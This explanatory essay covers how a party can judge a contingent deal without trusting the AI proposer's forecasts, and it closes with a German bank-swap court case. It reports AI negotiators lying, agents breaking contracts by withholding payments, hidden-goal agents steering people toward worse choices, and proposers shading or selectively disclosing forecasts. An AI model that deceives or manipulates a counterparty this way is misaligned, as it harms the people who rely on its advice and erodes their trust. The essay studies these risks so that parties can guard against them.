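# Checking deals with contingent payoffs without relying on the proposer's forecasts

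## What a party must estimate to judge a contingent deal

A contingent deal is an agreement whose payoff to a party depends on events that are still unknown when the parties sign it. Examples include crop insurance, book royalties, performance bonuses and contracts to deliver water in dry years. Most everyday purchases are simpler. Someone who pays $300 for a used bicycle exchanges a known sum for a known object, so she only has to decide which she would rather have. A farmer deciding whether crop insurance is worth the premium must first forecast how often her crop will fail and how much she will lose when it does.

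When an AI system proposes a deal, it is often also the easiest source of a forecast, because it needed one to design the terms. The party then has to judge the offer using the proposer's numbers. Few researchers have studied this exact problem. The closest work is on decisions under uncertainty, financial products and bargaining between people, and most of the relevant research on AI systems dates from 2025 and 2026.

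### States, net payoffs and expected values

Suppose an AI mediator proposes that an irrigation district give a nearby city some of its water in droughts, in return for a yearly fee. The payoffs depend on which of three possible futures, or *states*, occurs: a normal year, a moderate drought or a severe drought. The mediator estimates the probability of each state and what each side would gain or lose in it, in millions of dollars a year.

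| State | Probability | District | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 85% | +2 | −2 |
| Moderate drought | 10% | −4 | +6 |
| Severe drought | 5% | −16 | +24 |
| Expected net payoff | | +0.5 | +0.1 |

A party's *net payoff* in a state is what it gets from the deal in that state minus what it would have had in that state without the deal. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators, uses nearly the same measure. It defines a party's surplus as the value of the agreement minus the value of the party's best alternative, which negotiation researchers call its BATNA. The alternative has a single known value in *PieArena*'s scenarios, but in the water deal its value varies from state to state and nobody ever observes it directly. After a severe drought, the district will know what it earned with less water but will have to guess what it would have earned with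 all of it.

The *expected net payoff* is the sum of the net payoffs in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. With three states, this is p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃, where p is a probability and x is a net payoff. For the district, the sum is 0.85 × 2 − 0.10 × 4 − 0.05 × 16 = 1.7 − 0.4 − 0.8 = +0.5. For the city, it is −1.7 + 0.6 + 1.2 = +0.1. On the mediator's forecast, both sides gain on average, so a party that cares only about averages should sign.

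That conclusion rests entirely on the mediator's list of states, their probabilities and the payoff in each, and any of these can be wrong while the others are right. If the severe drought is five percentage points more likely and the normal year five points less likely, the district's expected net payoff falls to −0.4 while the city's rises to +1.4. If the probabilities are right but a severe drought kills orchard trees as well as the season's crop, so that the district loses 28 instead of the estimated 16, its expected net payoff is −0.1. The list of states may also be too short. If 2% of the probability moves from the normal years to a second severe year in a row, with the wells already low and a loss of 40, the district expects to lose about 0.3 a year, even though the mediator was nearly right about every state it listed.

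The district depends on the mediator more for some of these estimates than for others. It probably knows better than any outsider what its farmers lose when water runs short, but it has much less information about how often severe droughts will come. It also has no particular reason to notice a state that the mediator left out.

### Why parties make contingent deals

Fixed terms leave less to estimate, but Max Bazerman and James Gillespie argued in "Betting on the Future", a 1999 *Harvard Business Review* article, that negotiators are too quick to prefer them. Two parties with a common interest often fail to agree because they expect different futures, and each is too sure of its own prediction, or too suspicious of the other's motives, to give way. A contingent contract lets them bet on their disagreement without resolving it. For example, a board can link a chief executive's pay to the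 share price instead of arguing about where the price will go. Bazerman and Gillespie also argued that such contracts spread risk, expose deceit and give each side a reason to keep its promises.

In MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching case *Jessie Jumpshot*, an athlete negotiates with a team called the Sharks. She has an alternative worth $2.1 million, and the Sharks will pay at most $3.0 million in expectation. Jessie puts the chance that the team wins the title at 60%, and the Sharks put it at 10%. By their own estimates, each dollar of a bonus paid only if the team wins the title is therefore worth 60 cents to her and costs the Sharks 10 cents. With no salary and a $10 million title bonus, Jessie expects to receive $6 million, which is $3.9 million more than her alternative. The Sharks expect to pay $1 million, which is $2.0 million less than their maximum.

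Only $0.9 million of that $5.9 million would remain if both sides used the same forecast. Whatever the true chance of a title, the bonus costs the Sharks exactly what it brings Jessie, so their combined gain is the gap between her $2.1 million and their $3.0 million. The other $5 million exists only because they disagree about the chance of a title. If the true chance is below 21%, Jessie would have done better with her alternative, and if it is above 30%, the Sharks have overpaid. The slides present the difference in beliefs as an opportunity to create value for both sides, and by each side's own forecast it is one. But a party that took its 60% from the proposer has no forecast of its own to bet on.

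The other side may also know more. Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* reports a warning from the Harvard professor Guhan Subramanian that a homeowner who agrees to a punctuality bonus because they doubt the builder's schedule could be misinformed and overpay. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) analyzes a mathematical version of this situation, in which the party that designs the contract knows how the environment behaves and the party that accepts it acts on a different model. The designer first offers contracts whose acceptance or refusal reveals what the other side believes, then computes the lowest payments that will work given those beliefs. In the paper, a person delegates work to an AI system, but an AI proposer could use the same method on a person without lying about anything.

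Tolerance for risk also affects which contract terms suit the parties, and it sometimes favours fixed terms. *Financial Risk and the Burdens of Contracts* describes a company that offered an artist a royalty on her designs but ended up paying her an attractive fixed fee. The fee left the marketing risk with the company, which probably thought the risk smaller than she did and was better able to bear it. The earlier royalty offer had also suggested that the company feared weak sales. In the water deal, risk matters mostly to the district. An expected gain of half a million dollars is a poor reason to sign if losing $16 million in one year would bankrupt it.

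The water deal produces gains because water is worth more to the city than to the farms when it is scarce. The joint surplus, meaning the sum of both net payoffs in one state, is zero in a normal year, +2 in a moderate drought and +8 in a severe one. These gains are real in a way that most of Jessie's are not, because they don't depend on anyone disagreeing about the odds. How the two sides share them still depends on the odds. The district has in effect sold the city insurance for a premium of $2 million a year. If droughts come more often than the mediator forecast, the two sides together gain more, but the district loses.

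### The proposer's role

An AI system can propose such a deal as a neutral mediator, as another party's agent or as the party's own agent. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of design proposals from a research organisation, combines several of these roles. Each person tells an AI delegate openly what they want. The delegates then talk to one another through a mediating system, run by a trusted third party, that can receive private information without leaking it. The mediator searches for deals that all parties will think well of, and each delegate brings its principal (the person it represents) a proposal and an analysis of how hard it would be to get more.

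Forethought acknowledges that the security high-stakes negotiation needs isn't available today, and that nobody has solved the problem of getting an AI system to serve a principal's real interests over what pleases the principal in the moment. It also cites impossibility theorems under which some parties will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their position to the mediator, at least if the mediator is to find many good deals. Such misrepresentation would distort payoff estimates, such as a mediator's estimate of the district's drought losses based on what the district and the city have told it. The sketch of automated negotiation includes no step at which a principal checks the probabilities behind a contingent proposal.

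The problem can remain even when the proposer is the party's own agent. In Jessie's case, a human agent takes 5% of the salary and none of the bonus. The best deal for Jessie and the Sharks by their own beliefs pays no salary, so the agent would earn nothing from it, while a $2 million salary would earn the agent $100,000. According to the slides, the agent will therefore push for as large a salary as possible. An AI agent earns no commission, but its developer or operator may, and any of the three kinds of proposer may have reasons to shade a forecast.

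### How far AI negotiation has come

Companies already use AI to negotiate ordinary contracts. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that Walmart uses an autonomous platform to negotiate supplier contracts on a scale that would be impractical for human negotiators. They also held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then conducted 180,098 negotiations with one another over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job offer. Agents told to be warm reached agreement more often. Agents told to be dominant took more of the value when they closed a deal, but they reached an impasse more often.

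The agents negotiate well against people. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 bargain with business students at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 took about 60% of the surplus in a dispute over a property price. In a hiring case with several issues, the students led 54% to 46%, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI judges put the lie rates of other models in the benchmark at about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, and agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are best treated as a lower bound. The scores are only indirect evidence about forecasting, because the benchmark assigns every outcome a definite payoff, even in a scenario where licence payments depend on an approval.

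For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an AI agent and $100 to spend in December 2025, and let the agents trade the employees' belongings without consulting them further. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, at a median price of $12. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. People with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for deals that Opus made. The terms of these deals were fixed, and participants could inspect the goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls. A party to a contingent deal has less to inspect, and may have a good year even if the terms were bad.

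*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of contingent dealing. Two AI agents, a catering supplier and a customer, negotiate a contract covering several weeks of deliveries and payments in a simulated market where ingredient prices change, stock spoils and shipments go missing. The agents aren't told what a contract is worth, so they have to infer its value from how the weeks are likely to unfold. The researchers compute that value separately, as each side's expected payoff if both comply. They paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination across six environments, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement.

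In environments without randomness, the contracts came close to the best that the two sides could have reached. They did worse in the two highly random environments, where only 3 of the 9 pairings in one and 7 of the 9 in the other produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. Across all environments, 15.1% of the agreements failed to do so. A simple rule-based negotiator, which estimated the supplier's profit from average ingredient prices, reached mutually beneficial contracts even in a highly random environment. None of the AI agents' contracts contained a contingency clause, although such clauses could have made better contracts possible. When instructed to include contingencies, the agents added them, but this had little effect on how likely the contracts were to hold up. *It's a Bet!*, a social psychology article, argues that human negotiators construct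 contingent agreements mainly when they take a problem-solving approach to their differences.

By late 2026, AI agents can close deals, and when the terms are fixed they often close good ones. The evidence that they can value a deal under uncertainty is weak and comes from one simulated trade with three models.

### What software can prove about a contract

Sajja and colleagues also found that their agents often broke their contracts. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games against a cooperative supplier, typically by withholding the last payment after the goods arrived. Several groups are working on agreements that AI agents will keep. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), for instance, compares contracts that agents negotiate for themselves, written in forms ranging from formal to natural language.

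*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers the strongest guarantee. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. Before the agent doing the work can make a payment, send a document or take any other protected action, it must prove mathematically that the action respects the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Commitments are capped at €2,000, and €300 is held in escrow. The Airlock releases the escrow when the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets its money back. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, given stated assumptions about the software and its description of the outside world.

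The proof establishes only where the contingent €300 goes in each case. Whether the agency should take the job depends on how often the consulate refuses visas, and no proof about the contract can supply that number. Ciliberto and colleagues note that enforcing the clauses cannot repair an agreement whose terms are wrong. The district and the city could use the same method to make sure that water flows whenever the reservoir falls below an agreed level and that the fee arrives every year. But the proofs would be equally valid whether severe droughts came one year in twenty, as the mediator estimates, or one year in five.

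## How a proposer's forecast can mislead

The mediator in the water deal puts the chance of a severe drought at 5%. If the true figure is 10%, the district loses money on average. A proposer might distort the figure to get a signature, or report only those true facts that favour the deal. It could also make an honest mistake. A proposer that searches many possible deals and picks the one that looks best will tend to overestimate that deal's value, even if each estimate is unbiased. Most of what follows comes from economists' and psychologists' work on human advisers and sellers. The evidence from AI systems is mainly about persuasion.

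### Shaded probabilities

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. A stated probability nearly fits this definition. If the mediator gives a severe drought a one-in-twenty chance and one arrives in the first year, it can answer that one-in-twenty events do happen, and it may be right.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled advice of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, and it fits the water deal with a small change. Suppose the district chooses how much water to commit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best amount for the district is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale, and only the mediator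 knows it. The mediator would like the district to commit slightly more than that amount, and b is the difference.

If the district believed the mediator, the mediator would add b to every report. The district would expect this and subtract b, the mediator would then have reason to add more, and precise reports would soon convey no information. Vague reports can still be informative. With b = 0.1, the mediator can credibly say either "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the district responds with the midpoint of the range it hears, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true number is 0.2, the mediator would like the district to choose 0.3. The mediator tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

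The number of ranges the mediator can credibly distinguish is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The mediator can distinguish three ranges when b is 0.05, two when it is 0.1, and one when it is 0.25 or more. A single range covers the whole scale, so the report then gives no information. The model's main lesson is that the further apart the two sides' interests are, the less information advice can carry.

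The problem can be worse when the receiver makes a yes-or-no decision. Wolitzky notes that if the sender wants the receiver to accept whatever the facts are, no message can be informative, because the sender would always send whichever one gets a yes. A proposer rewarded only for signatures is in that position, so its 5% forecast deserves no weight by itself.

A proposer's comparisons between deals may still deserve some trust. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, earns the same from either, and knows what each is worth to a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller can truthfully say which is better for the buyer, since it gains nothing by lying. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides benefit. By the same reasoning, a proposer that earns the same from two water deals could be trusted to rank them, but not to say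 that either is worth signing. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because a seller who earned even slightly more from one good would probably recommend that one.

In these models, the receiver knows the sender's bias and discounts for it, so nobody is fooled on average and the only harm from bias is lost information. But a district that doesn't know the mediator's bias may take a shaded forecast of 5% at face value and sign a deal that loses it money. An AI system's bias is also harder to know than a broker's, because a broker's commission is written down, whereas a developer who trained a system to close deals may have taught it to shade forecasts without intending to or knowing it.

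### True facts, chosen to persuade

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where the sender can lie freely, to settings where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A proposer who cannot lie can still mislead by withholding information. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost, including purchase and fuel. Every figure on the chart may be right, but the buyer still doesn't know which other comparisons the salesman could have shown.

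*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much a sender can influence a decision by choosing what to investigate, even if it must report the full result. In the paper's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without more evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30%.

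The prosecutor does better with a cruder investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A judge who sees an incriminating result knows that it is right half the time. That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100. The judge understands what the prosecutor has done and cannot do better with the evidence available.

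The same numbers apply to a party that should sign 30 of every 100 deals it is offered and would refuse them all without advice. A proposer that chooses the study can get the party to sign 60. The party then signs 30 deals it should sign and 30 it should refuse, and correctly refuses the other 40, so it is right 70 times in 100. It would be right just as often if it refused every deal, so only the proposer benefits from the study.

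In the water deal, the mediator could mislead the district without inventing a rainfall figure, by choosing how many years of records to analyze, which weather stations to include, and where to draw the line between moderate and severe drought. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to an investigation before knowing the result and cannot hide or distort the findings. Their model doesn't cover a mediator that runs the analysis in private and then decides whether to mention it. In that case, the district should ask why it is seeing this analysis and not another.

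Disclosure theory, which Grossman and Milgrom began separately in 1981, shows how a district can learn what a mediator knows without asking, by treating silence as the worst news. Suppose the mediator has an audited estimate of what a severe drought would cost the district, equally likely to be $10, $20, $30 or $40 million, and can show it or keep quiet. If the district took silence to mean the average, $25 million, a mediator with an estimate of $10 or $20 million would gain by showing it. Silence would then mean $30 or $40 million, with an average of $35 million, so a mediator with an estimate of $30 million would show it too. Only a mediator with the $40 million estimate would stay silent, so the district would learn the estimate either way.

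The argument holds only if the district can verify the estimate when it sees it, knows that the mediator has one, and knows which numbers the mediator would rather hide. The mediator must also be able to show the estimate with little trouble or expense. And the district has to assume the worst when the mediator doesn't show it, which people often fail to do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown unless they got repeated feedback, which is scarce for someone who signs a ten-year water contract.

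The client is less likely to know what evidence exists when the proposer is an AI. A human consultant might run three versions of a drought analysis, and a client can ask for all three. An AI system can easily run thousands, and the client won't know which ones it ran. Scepticism works best on documents that the client can name in advance, such as the reservoir records since 1950 or the auditor's letter. It works less well on a probability, which nobody can audit in the same way. Too much scepticism is also a risk, because a district that assumes the worst may turn down a good deal if the mediator really has no estimate of the district's losses.

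### Errors that come from choosing the best

An honest proposer with accurate methods can still overstate the value of the deal it recommends. Suppose it considers 100 deals, each worth nothing to the party. Each of its estimates is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of $1 million. It then proposes the deal with the highest estimate.

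That deal will appear to be worth about 2.5. In *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, Cook (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such errors, assuming they follow a normal distribution. Because the distribution is symmetric, the expected highest value is half the gap, as Cook shows in a companion post. With three deals, the winner appears to be worth about 0.85. With 10,000, which an AI system could easily search, the winner appears to be worth more than 3.8. This happens because the proposer has picked the estimate with the largest upward error, even though no individual estimate is biased.

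James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 article in *Management Science*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The curse weakens when the options differ in actual value, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to a good option. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced a set of faulty simulation results but found that this pattern still held.

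Their remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, describes it as mixing the noisy estimate with a prior one. If the errors and the true values both follow bell curves, the rule is

corrected value = prior average + v / (v + e) × (estimate − prior average),

where v is the variance of true values across the deals considered and e is the variance of the errors. In the case of the 100 worthless deals, v is zero and the prior average is zero, so the rule cuts 2.5 to nothing. If the deals' true values vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 1 each, the best of 100 appears to be worth about 3.5 and is really worth about 1.8 on average. Searching has then found something good, but half of the apparent gain is an illusion.

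A party seldom has the figures it needs to make the correction. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes two independent papers that use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the spread of true values from the whole pool of options. But the party usually sees only the deal the proposer chose. It may not know whether the proposer considered 5 deals or 50,000, and even an honest proposer might not think to say.

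The problem gets worse when the proposer searches for terms that score well on the party's own valuation model. Such a model is usually wrong in the same direction every time in some situations, and the search will move towards those situations, so the errors are no longer random.

Suppose the district forgets its orchard trees and tells the mediator that it would lose $16 million in a severe drought, when it would really lose $28 million. The mediator looks for the years in which moving water creates the most joint surplus. On the district's figures, those are the severe drought years, with a surplus of 24 − 16 = $8 million. The actual surplus is 24 − 28 = −$4 million, so the transfer destroys value. A mediator that maximizes the total surplus will move as much water as it can in those years, which concentrates the deal where the district's model is most wrong. The mediator means no harm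 and may not know that the trees exist. Banks and insurers can deliberately produce the same effect when regulators publish their stress scenarios in advance.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* simulates deals in which the designer knows that the other side's model is wrong. The 20 trials used small random environments with five states, three possible actions and three steps. Compared with a case where both sides shared the true model, the designer promised larger payments in total but paid out less, and the accepting party expected a higher return than it got. The computation minimized what the designer would really pay, subject to the other side finding the contract worth accepting, and that was enough to attach large payments to outcomes that would seldom occur. These environments are much simpler than real deals, but an AI proposer with a better climate model than the district's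 could do the same with a drought clause.

### Different forecasts for different parties

A proposer can also make a worthless deal attractive to both sides. Suppose a mediator tells Ana that the chance of rain tomorrow is 60% and tells Ben that it is 40%. The mediator then suggests a bet: Ben pays Ana $1 if it rains, and Ana pays Ben $1 if it doesn't. Ana expects to gain 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20. Ben believes a dry day is 60% likely, so he also expects to gain $0.20. Both sign, even though one will gain exactly what the other loses. They would see this if they added their two payoffs for each outcome, but each looks only at their own.

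This can happen without the mediator lying. A language model may give different probabilities in two separate conversations, especially if each person's questions favor a different answer. Or each side may have brought its own forecast. When the forecasts differ, a mediator like the one in Forethought's design can easily find deals that both sides like by adding side bets. A $1 bet adds $0.20 to what Ana and Ben each think the deal is worth, and a $1 million bet adds $200,000. If nobody accounts for risk, a search for the highest combined rating will raise the stakes until Ana or Ben has no more money to bet.

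Economists usually treat a deal that everyone prefers as an improvement, a rule known as the Pareto principle. Philippe Mongin criticized it in "Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle" (2016), pointing out that people can agree on a choice while disagreeing on the reasons for it. If Ana wants a bet because she thinks rain is likely and Ben wants it because he thinks rain is unlikely, their reasons cannot both be right. Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity* and argued that it shouldn't have the authority of real agreement.

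Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler turned a similar objection into a test in "No-Betting-Pareto Dominance" (2014). They contrast beliefs with tastes. If one person prefers apples and another oranges, a swap helps both and neither has made a mistake. If two people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them is probably wrong. A deal passes their test if every party prefers it given their own beliefs and there is at least one forecast under which all of them would gain. The rain bet fails because no single chance of rain gives both Ana and Ben a positive expected payoff. The water deal passes because both sides gain under the mediator's own forecast.

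The test is quite permissive, since a small real gain is enough for a much larger bet to pass. Jessie Jumpshot's title bonus passes because she and the Sharks would both gain if the chance of a title were 25%. The real gain is $0.9 million, but most of the value they think they are creating comes from their disagreement about that chance.

There is a serious case for letting people act on their own beliefs anyway. The parties often know more about their circumstances than whoever would overrule them, and an outsider who says one of them is mistaken needs a better forecast than either party has. Bazerman and Gillespie's contingent contracts depend on this freedom. A bet also gives each side a reason to improve its forecast, and it penalizes those who are confidently wrong. People accept that investors may take risks based on their own judgment, and it isn't obvious why a negotiated contract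 should be different.

Much of this case depends on each party having formed its own beliefs. A farmer who has watched the river for thirty years and thinks the official drought figure is too high has good reason to bet. Ana and Ben have no such knowledge. They disagree only because the mediator gave them different numbers, and they would have no bet to make if they compared notes. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly disagree about a probability. Real people don't satisfy his conditions, but his result explains why the other side's eagerness to bet is evidence about the probability. A mediator that carries messages privately and keeps each side from seeing the other's forecast removes that evidence.

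### Influence on the person reading the forecast

So far we have assumed that the reader of the forecast is more or less rational. But experiments show that a number can influence people's judgments even when they have good reason to ignore it.

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. This effect, called *anchoring*, also occurs in experts. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) gave estate agents different asking prices for the same house, then had them inspect and appraise it. The agents' appraisals rose by about 41 cents for each extra dollar in the asking price. In a contingent deal, the proposer's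 5% is the first number the district sees. A district that tries to correct it will probably start from 5% and adjust too little.

In his essay *Game Over*, Oxford law professor Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI negotiators to make precise use of the influence of opening offers. Companies could train them on data from similar deals to choose the opening number and tailor the message to the person. He also cites evidence that people adjust their counteroffers less when they bargain with an algorithm, because they assume it is precise and draws on broad market knowledge. Eidenmüller ran no experiments himself. He thinks AI tools could also make negotiations more transparent, but he expects large businesses to own the best tools and take most of the surplus.

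A natural defence is to make advisers disclose their interests, a common legal remedy that Germany's highest civil court applied to a bank that sold a swap to its own client. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). They paid participants to estimate accurately how much money was in jars of coins, which the participants saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could study the jars more closely, sent each estimator a suggested value. The researchers paid some advisers for their estimator's accuracy and others for a high estimate, and they told one group of estimators about that conflict of interest.

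| Adviser's position | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| Paid for high estimates, hidden | about $20 | about $17 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but advisers had raised their suggestions by even more, so disclosure made the estimates less accurate. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they may feel that it is acceptable to mislead someone who has been warned. There is no reason to assume that an AI proposer shares the second motive. The first is only a strategy, which a system rewarded for results could learn. The experiment was a brief exchange between students about jars of coins, so it shows that disclosure can backfire, but not how often it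 does in real advice.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) is the closest AI experiment to a conflicted adviser. In it, 233 people talked to one of three AI agents about financial choices, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. One agent tried to help them. The other two had a hidden goal of steering them towards a worse option, and one of these also had psychological tactics to use. In the financial decisions, 35.8% of the people who talked to the helpful agent moved towards harmful options. The figure was 62.3% for the agent with only the hidden goal and 59.6% for the one that also had the tactics, so an instruction to pursue a hidden goal was apparently enough without them.

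*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned bonuses for successful persuasion. In a live chat, a persuader tried to steer each quiz taker towards a right or a wrong answer. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and some questions asked for short-term forecasts. They went along with the model about 68% of the time and with the human persuaders about 60% of the time. Compared with quiz takers who had no persuader, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when the model argued for wrong answers and rose by about 12 when it argued for right ones. Persuasive skill can therefore make a dishonest forecast more harmful, even though it also helps people accept an honest one.

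That model is now old. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Neither task is the same as convincing a water district that severe droughts are rare, and no published experiment seems to have measured how far an AI proposer can shift a party's probability estimates in a contingent deal. But the subject of rainfall alone is unlikely to make a district official harder to persuade than the people in these studies.

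Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), used three experiments, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, to examine what makes the systems persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made the models as much as 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The gains came largely from packing the conversation with information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. So a long, detailed justification for the 5% should not make the district trust that figure more until somebody has checked the details.

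## Swaps and structured credit, where sellers supplied the valuations

Banks sold contingent deals together with their own forecasts long before AI systems could. Their most common product of this kind is the interest-rate *swap*, in which two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on future interest rates. Each payment is a percentage of a notional amount, a sum used only to calculate the payments. The bank that designs a swap usually also calculates its value, and many customers have no other valuation to compare it with. Courts and regulators in several countries have had to decide what a bank in this position must tell the customer. None of these cases involved an AI system, so any lessons for AI proposers are inferred from human sellers.

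### The Ille Papier swap

In February 2005, Deutsche Bank sold a five-year swap to Ille Papier, a medium-sized German company that supplies washroom hygiene products. Ille Papier was already paying fixed rates of 5.25% and 5.29% on two simpler swaps with another bank. Interest rates had fallen since it signed them, and Deutsche Bank offered the new swap as a way to reduce the cost. These facts come from *Bankenhaftung aus Anlageberatung* (2011), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof).

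The new swap had a notional amount of €2 million. The bank would pay 3% a year in half-yearly instalments, or about €30,000 each time. The company would pay 1.5% in the first year, or about €15,000 each time. After that, its rate depended on the *spread*, which is the ten-year interest rate minus the two-year rate:

new rate = previous rate + 3 × (strike − spread)

The strike, a threshold written into the contract, started at 1.00 percentage point and fell in steps to 0.55 in the last year. The company's rate went down whenever the spread was above the strike and up whenever it was below. The rate could not fall below zero, but it had no upper limit.

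At the time of the sale, the spread was 1.02 points. Suppose it had dropped to 0.50 by the first half-year in which the formula applied. The company's rate would be 1.5 + 3 × (1.00 − 0.50) = 3.0%, so each side would owe €30,000 and no money would change hands. If the spread were still 0.50 six months later, the formula would start from 3.0% and give 4.5%. The company would owe €45,000 and pay the bank the €15,000 difference. Because the formula started from the previous rate, each period with a low spread raised the starting rate for the next, even if the spread stopped falling.

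The table extends this calculation to the whole contract, assuming that the spread stays at one level from the second year to the fifth.

| Spread in years two to five | Company's rate in the last half-year | Company's total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 or more | 0% | +€270,000 |
| 1.02 (unchanged) | 0% | +€229,500 |
| 0.70 | 3.3% | −€21,000 |
| 0.50 | 8.1% | −€237,000 |
| 0.20 | 15.3% | −€561,000 |
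| 0 | 20.1% | −€777,000 |

The company could gain at most €270,000, which was also the most the bank could lose. The company's losses had no limit, and a fall of about a third in the spread was enough to wipe out its gain.

The bank's staff told the company that they expected the spread to widen. Jansen's *Case Note—Judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice of Germany)* describes this forecast as a decisive element of the sales meetings. But the table shows that a wider spread was worth at most €40,500 more to the company than an unchanged one. The company needed an estimate of how likely the spread was to fall, and how far. The presentation warned that the company would pay more than it received if the spread dropped sharply, and described the possible loss as "theoretically unlimited", but it gave the company little idea of how easily that could happen.

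Part of the trouble was that the formula looks simple. Jansen points out that anyone with a calculator can work out one payment, but estimating the risk over five years takes complex statistical models, because the result depends on the spread on eight particular dates. He doubts that a medium-sized business could employ people to do this. In the first lawsuits, several German courts confused calculating a payment with estimating the risk.

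The bank did have such a model. It estimated the future payments from forward rates, which are the rates the market sets today for future borrowing, and converted them into a present value. On the day of signing, this *mark-to-market value* was about −€80,000 for the company, or 4% of the notional amount. The bank had set the terms to produce that value but did not mention it. In the same meetings, it did tell the company that its two swaps with the other bank had negative values of €124,700 and €130,825.

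The spread began to shrink that autumn. In January 2007, the company paid €566,850 to get out of the contract. It then sued for €541,074, which was that payment minus the interest it had received.

### What the German courts decided

The company lost in two lower courts. The appeal court thought nobody could reliably predict interest rates years ahead, so the company's claim that most experts had expected the spread to shrink didn't matter. It considered the starting value a theoretical figure that mattered only if the company left the swap early. It also noted that the company had brought an economist to the meetings and that its managing director had admitted signing without understanding the model. By Jansen's count, banks had won seven of the eleven appeal rulings on swaps of this type.

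In March 2011, the Bundesgerichtshof reversed the decision and awarded the company the full amount because the bank had hidden a conflict of interest. The bank was supposed to want the company to gain, since it was the company's adviser, but as the other party to the swap it would profit only if its own forecast failed. The court did not find that the forecast was wrong or dishonest. Under German law, a bank's recommendation only has to be defensible when the bank makes it, and the customer bears the risk that it turns out badly.

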